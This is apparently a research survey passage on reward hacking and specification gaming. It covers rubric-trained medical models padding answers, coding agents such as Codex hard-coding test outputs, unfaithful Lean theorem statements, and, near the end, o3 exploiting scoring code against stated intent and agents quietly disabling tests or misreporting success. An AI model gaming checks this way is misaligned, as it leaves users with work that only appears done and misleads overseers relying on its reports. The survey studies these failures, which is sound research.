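*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to adding the criterion scores together. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it with two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each conversation, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on a weighted sum of criterion scores raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

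When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model answered with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text. In another case, the model did not tell the user to call 911 until after 2,165 characters.

The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, a smaller change than the 1.1 points added by a harmless paraphrase. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference, because no criterion forbade it.

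They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria were scored. They sorted each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. A group's combined weight counted toward the reward only if all its criteria were met. Naming an item now lowered the reward by 0.3 instead of raising it by 7.3. After training, appropriateness was 34.9, a recovery of 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Coverage was 33.8, slightly higher than with the plain sum.

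### Why requiring everything at once changes the incentive

Suppose a rubric has three criteria of equal weight, and a model satisfies them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Assume also that success on one is independent of success on the others. The expected reward is then

- for the sum: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67
- for the joint condition: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16

Training depends on how much the expected reward rises per unit of improvement on a single criterion. This rate is always one third for the sum, while for the joint condition it is the product of the other two probabilities.

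| Criterion | Rate under the sum | Rate under the joint condition |
|---|---|---|
| Each easy one (0.9) | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| The hard one (0.2) | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Raising the hard criterion's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore adds 0.033 under the sum and 0.081 under the joint condition. The sum gives the same reward for the same increase in any criterion's probability, so an optimizer improves whichever criterion is easiest to improve. A medical rubric with about thirty criteria has many easy ones, such as a reminder to drink water. Deciding urgency correctly is harder because it takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack.

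The joint condition matches the meaning of refinement in requirements engineering, where the sub-goals secure the goal only when all of them are met. Meeting two of three sub-goals does not guarantee the goal, but a sum still awards two thirds of the marks. The zoo's welded-shut turnstile would likewise earn half marks, because it stops people from entering without paying. A list of weighted criteria drops the relation among the parts, which is one kind of context that refinement can lose. Restoring that relation without adding or rewording any criteria undid a third of the damage. This is unusually direct evidence for the premise that dropped context would have ruled out the exploit.

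Summing criterion scores is reasonable for softgoals, where each part helps and none is indispensable. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions where breadth is part of the goal, the plain sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for the study's grouped method. Rubric writers would therefore need to record which criteria depend on each other and which can simply be summed.

Joint conditions also have drawbacks. The rate for each criterion equals the joint probability divided by that criterion's own probability, so the incentive is largest for whichever criterion the model meets least often, even if it is unimportant. And if one criterion is very hard, the model may learn nothing. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02 and eight answers per question, all eight would fail about 88 percent of the time, leaving no better answer to reinforce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar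 problem when it merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing item. In about two thirds of the answer groups, every answer received the same reward, and coverage was lower than when the checklist was divided into several groups of criteria.

Verifier errors make this harder. The most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting an answer that met only one of two joint requirements, so a verifier asked whether a whole group of criteria is met may pass the group when only some of them are. Checking each criterion separately and multiplying the verdicts avoids this problem, but the errors compound. If a verifier recognizes each satisfied criterion 90 percent of the time, it will pass a fully correct group of five only 59 percent of the time.

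Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tried a softer rule. They had a language model mark which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence makes sense only if the facts are right. If the prerequisite probably fails, the dependent criterion loses part of its credit. Suppose the evidence criterion scores 0.9 by itself, the facts are right with probability 0.3, and a failed prerequisite leaves 20 percent of the credit, which is the system's setting for a strong dependence. The criterion then earns 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. Averaged over three benchmarks, one small model scored 72.6 with this rule and 66.4 with a plain sum that ignored the dependencies. With a strict rule that removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, it scored 64.0, worse than with the plain sum. But at least two of those benchmarks grade answers with rubrics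 of their own, so the comparison might miss damage that appears only when judges look beyond a checklist.

### Missing criteria or the way they are combined

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to rubrics that omit important failures. In response, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that combining the same criteria differently is enough to change the outcome. The table gives its results for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. Each result is averaged over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

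| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
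| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, the study's own method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus the criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The controls for length and weights are convincing. Answers became 42 percent shorter without becoming much more appropriate, so verbosity alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness. The data do not explain it either, since appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers from the same collection instead of rewarding it by the sum. A penalty for departing from the original model substantially improved training with the sum only when it was so strong that the model hardly changed.

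In the control with an overall score, a judge reads a checklist and then gives one mark from 1 to 10. The judge can take off marks for rambling even if no criterion mentions it, so this control may add missing criteria as well as change how the judge combines the existing ones. The verbatim grouping isolates the effect of how criteria are combined much better.

The best evidence for the competing explanation, that the rubrics were missing criteria, is in the study's own appendix. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every checklist, requiring an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose by 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping. They caution that this criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria test, so adding it tells the model part of what it will be judged on. Still, if a rubric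 omits something people care about, the missing-criteria explanation predicts that adding it should help.

So neither explanation is sufficient. ProRubric groups the criteria, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that voids the group's credit. Combined with the appropriateness criterion, ProRubric recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points, or about 60 percent. Nobody has explained the rest, though credit still adds up across groups, so the model can raise its score by adding material.

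The two explanations are also compatible in theory. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound on the harm from omitted criteria. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises the reward fastest. The error in that gradient is at most

(typical size of the model's response to an update) × (total weight of the omitted criteria)

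so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit on the error. But the proof assumes that the true reward is itself a weighted sum, which means that omission is the only thing that can go wrong. If the real goal needs several things at once, a complete list can still mislead when someone adds it up.

A missing constraint and a missing relation are both lost context, so which explanation accounts for more of the damage matters less to the argument about refinement than whether anyone had the context to begin with. Physicians evidently did, because they wrote the criterion about buried referrals. The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated, so the context was probably lost because nobody asked the physicians about those questions.

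### Repairing rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria as written but left a random 30 to 50 percent of them out of the reward at each training step. This was meant to keep a shortcut that satisfies one stock criterion, such as opening every answer with bullet points to look "well organized", from being rewarded every time. They trained on one judge's scores and measured answer quality with a stronger judge. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points. Late in training, dropout scored higher than the ordinary method by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine.

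Dropout slows the decline but does not supply what the rubric lacks. Peak scores were about the same with and without it, so stopping training early would have achieved much of the benefit, provided one knew when to stop. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because any duplicate that remains keeps rewarding the same shortcut. In medicine, giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers did worse than making no change. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to exploit those same criteria.

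Other researchers look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model try to write a bad answer that earns full marks under a draft rubric. For a question about the capital of France, for example, a rubric that checks only for "Paris" also accepts an answer that places Paris in Asia. If an independent judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one go.

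Writing out the bad answer was essential. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7 percent. The number of criteria hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less gaming, because the experiment did not compare the rubric's score with quality during training. Language models also supplied all the context, and they can restore what any informed reader would expect but not what a particular hospital or customer wants.

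A rubric can also change during training. Rezaei and colleagues compared answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, and asked a language model to identify important differences that the rubric did not yet cover. This added about eight criteria per question. The method can catch habits that nobody would think to forbid in advance. One model had learned to praise its own answers ("The following advice is the most relevant"), which misled the judge into agreeing. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the win rate was 55.0 percent with this method and 46.4 percent with fixed human-written rubrics. Adding the same general criteria to every question gave only 44.4 percent, so criteria based on actual answers were more useful than general ones.

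After a correction for length, though, those figures shrink to 28.0 percent for fixed rubrics and 30.4 for evolving ones, against 28.2 for the untrained model. Nearly all of the apparent gain from fixed rubrics on this benchmark may therefore have come from longer answers. Rezaei and colleagues also trained a model on a judge's overall score without any criteria, and it did worse than with human-written rubrics on every benchmark they used. Together with the results for a judge that reads the criteria before giving one score, this suggests that the criteria carry useful information and that much of the harm comes from adding them up. (Learned overall rewards have their own history of exploitation.)

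*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to models that write research reports, on the grounds that fixed criteria cannot adapt to what a model discovers in training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules as new exploits appear. Each rule can be added only after an exploit appears, so the method depends on someone or something noticing it.

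### Small models, AI judges and domains without a collapse

Nearly all of these experiments used models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial systems. Appropriateness fell as badly at 8 billion parameters as at 4 billion (from 62.5 to 29.5), but that range is too narrow to predict what a frontier model would do. Such a model might satisfy the hard criteria more easily, or find subtler ways to satisfy the easy ones. Both Mahmoud and colleagues and the developers of rubric dropout trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences they report could be due to chance.

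Language models did almost all the judging. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored appropriateness, agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as other physicians did (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure of agreement), though the gap was wider on one theme, the complexity of responses (0.45 against 0.57). The measured drop in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points according to DeepSeek, 19 according to GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 according to a model from the same family as the training judge.

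For each of four domains, the table compares the untrained model with one trained on a weighted sum. Appropriateness is a score on four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first. The last two columns give the share of decided comparisons in which a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
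|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum worked. On science tasks, the two judges disagreed about whether the trained model's fuller answers were worth their length, so whether gaming occurred depends on what the reader wanted. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that when they gave a judge one of several known biases, the model exploited it in only six of eight settings.

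The type of criterion explains part of the pattern. Many medical criteria require an answer to mention something, and naming the item raised the reward about a third as much as adding real material. Science criteria more often require a derivation or a calculated value, and naming the item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 trials. The science model had to add real content to raise its score, so it lost less, although much of that content was more than the question called for. In writing, the weighted sum also rewarded unrequested material, almost as much as in medicine, but the writing still improved, and nobody has yet explained why.

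## Tests and formal statements as stand-ins for intent

A judge applying a rubric can misread an answer. Software tests and proof checkers leave less room for this error, because a test normally returns the same verdict on every run and a proof checker accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows. If a result passes such a check but still isn't what people wanted, the fault more likely lies in what the check required than in how someone applied it. Tests and formal statements are therefore a good place to look for exploits that lost context would explain.

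### Features tested one at a time

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task the agent received a full written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, most of which exercised a single feature. It wrote code, ran the tests and revised. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. These added no new requirements, and the written specification warned that people would use the features together. The measure was:

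gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In the database task, the visible tests checked separately whether the program could select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might join employees to departments, group them by department and filter the result. One program had a separate piece of code for each command and no shared record of which columns existed, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added. It passed every visible test and 35 percent of the hidden ones.

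Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but their gaps varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The most blatant exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup program because it favoured the version with the best score on the visible tests.

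### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an honest programmer could produce one too. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly in 90 percent of cases, and its author has debugged it until every visible test passes. If the errors are independent, a hidden test that combines four features will pass about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), 34 points below the visible pass rate. Larger programs have more features to combine, so the gap would also grow with size.

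Several of the results fit this reading. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. When the researchers inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits like the lookup table. Far more often, features failed to work together or the program mishandled unusual cases.

To help separate the two explanations, they added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should help an agent that could combine features but had no incentive to, and do little for one that couldn't. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, barely changed on several other tasks, and rose by 25 points on the C compiler. Missing incentives therefore seem to explain most of the gap on the database task, while inability probably explains much of it elsewhere.

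As with the grouped medical rubrics, restoring the relation among the parts undid some of the damage. But the database agent could read about that relation in its written specification from the start, so giving an optimizer the context may do little if the score doesn't depend on it.

Inability should matter less as models improve. The agents in this study ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have since released much stronger ones. METR evaluates AI systems, and its *june 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks.

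Searching longer also makes an optimizer stronger, but it had a different effect from using a better model. The gap did not disappear as agents kept revising, and the worst gaps often widened. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier study, included as an appendix, in which agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with an improved visible score exceeded the share with an improved hidden score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

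This supports the premise that a strong optimizer uses what the specification no longer rules out, though the count includes some innocent cases, since an honest speed-up of a part that hardly affects total training time would qualify as hacking. The team also had agents stop after each apparent improvement and review their own work for hacking. That cut the hacking rate on the kernel tasks from 78.5 to 59.1 percent, but on a set of algorithm-design tasks the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

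A C compiler that Claude wrote under continuous human supervision passed all of its developers' tests, which used more than 900 C programs from a suite widely used to check production compilers. It scored 83.3 percent on the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject these, but Claude's accepted them because the suite contained only valid programs.

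Anyone who knows C could have supplied the missing requirement that the compiler reject invalid programs, so this is a good example of context that existed but never reached the tests. It is a weaker example of gaming, because accepting invalid programs did not raise the compiler's test score. However, writing the code to reject them would have taken effort that the tests did not reward. The model of omitted attributes predicts this kind of neglect, which need not involve anything that looks like a trick.

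### Changes that pass the tests and still get refused

In a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code, most of which had passed an automatic grader. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. Their acceptance rate, adjusted for their strictness, was about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate. The adjustment was based on a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged, of which the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. The AI models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, which human contributors usually have.

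Newer data still show a difference between agents' changes and people's. Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 performance improvements from each group, collected through June 2026. Projects merged 54.4 percent of the agents' changes and 73.3 percent of the people's. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked merged changes and found that those from agents had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10 in 100 human changes needed a fix, about 15 in 100 agent changes would.

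Maintainers in the March comparison refused some changes because they broke other code or did not fix the problem, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests left out those conventions, but few people would call ignoring them an exploit. Complaints about a change's purpose bear more directly on lost intent. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database software Apache DataFusion, reports still seeing a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) is more positive, reporting that the AI fixes people sent to SwiftTerm, a terminal program library, went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right within about a year.

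Practitioners seem to know that passing tests is weak evidence of purpose. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, asked how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed all automatic checks. For added tests, 79.5 percent were willing if a person had written the change and 61.5 percent if an AI had. The drop between human and AI changes was largest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without altering its behaviour. Code should pass the same tests before and after refactoring, so passing them is almost no evidence that the reorganization was worth doing. Some of the drop may simply be distrust of AI, since respondents knew who had written each change.

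### Tests that demand too much

Turning a purpose into tests can also add demands that nobody intended. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark that takes real changes from software projects, describes each to a model and runs tests on the model's version. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. An automated review with a human making the final judgment found faults in 200 of 731 tasks, and experienced engineers found them in 249. The faults mostly fell into four groups:

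- tests that insist on details of the implementation that the description never mentioned
- descriptions that omit requirements which the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer
- tests that cover too little, so that an incomplete solution passes
- descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour

OpenAI traces the faults to the tasks' origins. People wrote the original descriptions and tests while working together, often with long discussions between maintainers and contributors. The tests checked one particular change and did not have to accept every good alternative. Once the benchmark's makers separated the descriptions and tests from the discussions, incidental details became requirements.

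Only the tests with too little coverage leave room for specification gaming. The engineers found that fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the automated review found it in 4.1 percent. But the scores are hard to trust, because they could be too high or too low. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the models passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, even if every failure was on a broken task. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions, and others may be lucky guesses about unstated details.

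The formula S, K ⊢ R does not rule out tests that are too strict. A specification that accepts only one implementation can guarantee the goal while excluding every other good way to reach it. We therefore need two conditions, which Lahiri (2026) separates in *Intent Formalization*. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Tests that require incidental details are unsound, and tests that cover too little are incomplete.

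### A formal specification that an empty list satisfies

Exact language doesn't prevent incompleteness. Lahiri gives the example of a function that takes two lists and returns their common elements. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for it, which is a formal statement of what must be true of the result. In words, it required that:

- for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in both lists
- the result contains no repeats

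Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". But an empty list satisfies it for any inputs, because the list contains nothing that could break either rule. A program that always returned an empty list could therefore be formally proved correct. Changing one symbol, from "if" to "if and only if", fixes the specification by requiring the result to contain every shared element.

Lahiri's method for finding such faults needs only examples of correct behaviour, not a program. It replaces the correct output with altered ones and counts how many the specification rejects. The table applies the idea to the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], with alterations chosen for illustration.

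| Proposed result | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |

The original rejects two of the four wrong results and the repaired version rejects all four. Both versions would accept [3, 2]. Whether they should depends on whether the user cares about order, which no calculation can determine. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, and favours showing users small examples to approve or reject.

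Anyone who asks for the common elements of two lists wants all of them, and the reviewers presumably read that into the specification because they knew what it was for. The example shows how refinement can drop context without anyone noticing. It does not show an optimizer exploiting the gap, since Lahiri reports no program that returned the empty list. However, a search that preferred short programs would probably find one.

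### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians who want a computer to check a proof usually write it in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then verifies each step. The theorem's formal statement serves as the specification, and the kernel is a far more reliable verifier than any language model applying a rubric. Checking a proof also relies on other software, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in an older version of Lean that let at least three incomplete AI proofs appear to succeed. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

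Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician might naturally write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mathematician took for granted that the numbers were positive.

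Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to measure AI provers. Across 13 overlapping versions with about 10,000 problems, their programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 were real faults. Half of the proven faults were in one collection that declared statements as axioms, which a prover may cite without proving them.

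Many of the warnings involved Lean's conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 - 3 and 2 / 0 both equal 0, so a statement that looks right on paper can have a different meaning in Lean. Other problems had lost a hypothesis or gained contradictory ones in translation. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when equality holds.

These faults can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In another collection, some statements were weaker than the problems they came from, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

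The risk is greater when one system writes both the statement and the proof, because it can succeed by choosing an easier theorem. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, March 2026) reports a test of Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a complete, verified proof for 97.6 percent of them, but only 67.3 percent of its formal statements matched the problems. The figures don't show whether Aristotle tended to choose easier theorems, because an accidental mistranslation would look the same.

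An excerpt from *LeanSide* (2026) gives a clearer case of a check changing the meaning of what it was supposed to check. LeanSide translates students' written proofs into Lean one step at a time. Each translation is meant to represent what the student wrote, but the system revises it until it compiles, which means that Lean accepts it as well formed. Experts judged 2 percent of the translations of correct steps unfaithful, compared with 18 percent of the translations of incorrect steps. One student left out a transpose, an operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and so multiplied two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean could not accept that step as written, so the system revised the translation until it had silently corrected the student's mistake. Twelve of the unfaithful translations arose this way.

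### What the Erdős problems reveal about selection

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open questions, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI system called Aletheia on the 700 that Bloom still listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). A built-in verifier kept 212 answers that looked promising, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them.

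| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematically wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a different question from the one Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 |

Four out of five technically correct answers, 50 in all, did not address the intended question. Most of these misreadings occurred because Aletheia had not received the website's explanations of how it uses certain terms, and it often chose another valid meaning. This is lost context in the strict sense, because the explanations existed in writing but did not reach the solver. Nothing suggests that Aletheia preferred the easier readings, so this is not evidence of gaming.

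Yet selection made the result resemble what an optimizer would produce. Fifty answers are only 7 percent of the 700 problems. A misreading often turned a hard problem into a trivial one, so misread problems were far more likely to yield a correct answer and pass the filters. Even if a system misreads few questions, someone who keeps only the answers that pass a correctness check will collect the misread ones. This bears on the premise about strong optimizers because a gap in a specification can dominate the results even when no process searches for it.

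In some cases Erdős himself made the omission. Problem 75 asks for a graph, a network of points joined by lines, that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must differ in colour, yet in which every finite part has a large set of points with no lines between them. Aletheia answered a stronger version of this question that Erdős had also suggested. Bloom's website had copied that version accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the paper had left out a limit on how many points the graph could have. Feng and colleagues learned of the missing limit only after consulting outside experts.

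Something similar had happened with problem 124, which Aristotle solved in November 2025. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, raised the result on a Lean forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm the formal statement first. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved the weaker version. An unexpectedly easy success can therefore be a sign that the specification is missing something.

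AI has improved so much at mathematics since 2025 that the 13 answers from that year don't show what it can solve now. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By September an internal Anthropic model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted the proof of their central theorem, which states that a certain space matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture.

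Readers still have to compare the formal statement with the claim. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked one such space, while the accompanying papers state broader results, including that infinitely many exist. OpenAI had released Lean code for 290 other theorems in October. Xena notes that in about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

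### Catching unfaithful statements

Researchers have begun to automate part of this comparison. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a method for problems with a definite answer. A language model writes the formal statement twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and AI provers try to prove both. If both versions are provable, the statement cannot express the original question. In one experiment, the provers proved at least one version of 46 percent of statements and both versions of 5.4 percent, which is about one in nine of the statements with any proof. Stronger translation models produced fewer unfaithful statements, so part of this problem should shrink as models improve.

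The system in *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) takes an informal theorem and derives simpler claims that should follow from it, and others that should be enough to prove it. It then checks whether the same relations hold for the formal version. In the common-elements example, one claim that should follow would be that 2 is in the result whenever 2 is in both lists. That does not follow from the original postcondition, so the test would show that the postcondition is too weak.

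On a collection of translations with known errors, such as a dropped hypothesis, this method caught 89.6 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of the good ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3 percent of the faulty ones. Mohammad and Sheikh note that their main method, which relies on provability, cannot detect when the formal version follows a different convention from the original but every derived claim still comes out the same. They propose a separate structural test for these cases.

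Reading the statement may also be impractical. Xena describes a formal proof, by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand the statement, a reader would need about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, and for this theorem that evidence is fairly strong. If a faulty definition left one group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and nobody could prove it. But a proof doesn't guard against errors that make a statement weaker, as with the common elements, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

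## Gaming without lost context: two objections

Two kinds of evidence count against the premise that the context lost in decomposition would have ruled out the exploits. Language models often exploit a measure even when they have enough context to identify what their users want, which suggests that missing context isn't the cause. Optimizers also exploit rewards that nobody decomposed, so decomposition can't be the only source of specification gaming.

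### Models that can state the intent

The agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known it was defeating the game's purpose. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that this explanation no longer fits language models, which can describe in some detail what their designers want. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 for a fast numerical routine. o3 instead wrote a program that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

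On another task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. Even when the prompt described the task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 exploited the scoring in 14 of 20 runs.

o3 did this at a rate of 0.7 percent on METR's general software tasks and at a rate more than 43 times higher on a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder.

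The claim that models know the intent has limits. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits matched what the user wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar results in tests of hacking skill, where rules limit what a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes broke the rules, but when asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong in less than half of cases. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules.

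Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, suggests from personal observation of models released in 2026 that the part of an AI that answers questions may not control the part that writes code. Similarly, an ambassador can sincerely promise peace while the government at home prepares for war. If so, o3's ten answers show that the model contained the information, but not that the part that chose the exploit had access to it.

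In some cases the agent clearly had the relevant knowledge when it acted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that some agents reasoned in writing that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. Such cases were uncommon. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success each appeared in about 2 percent of sessions.

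### What instructions can change

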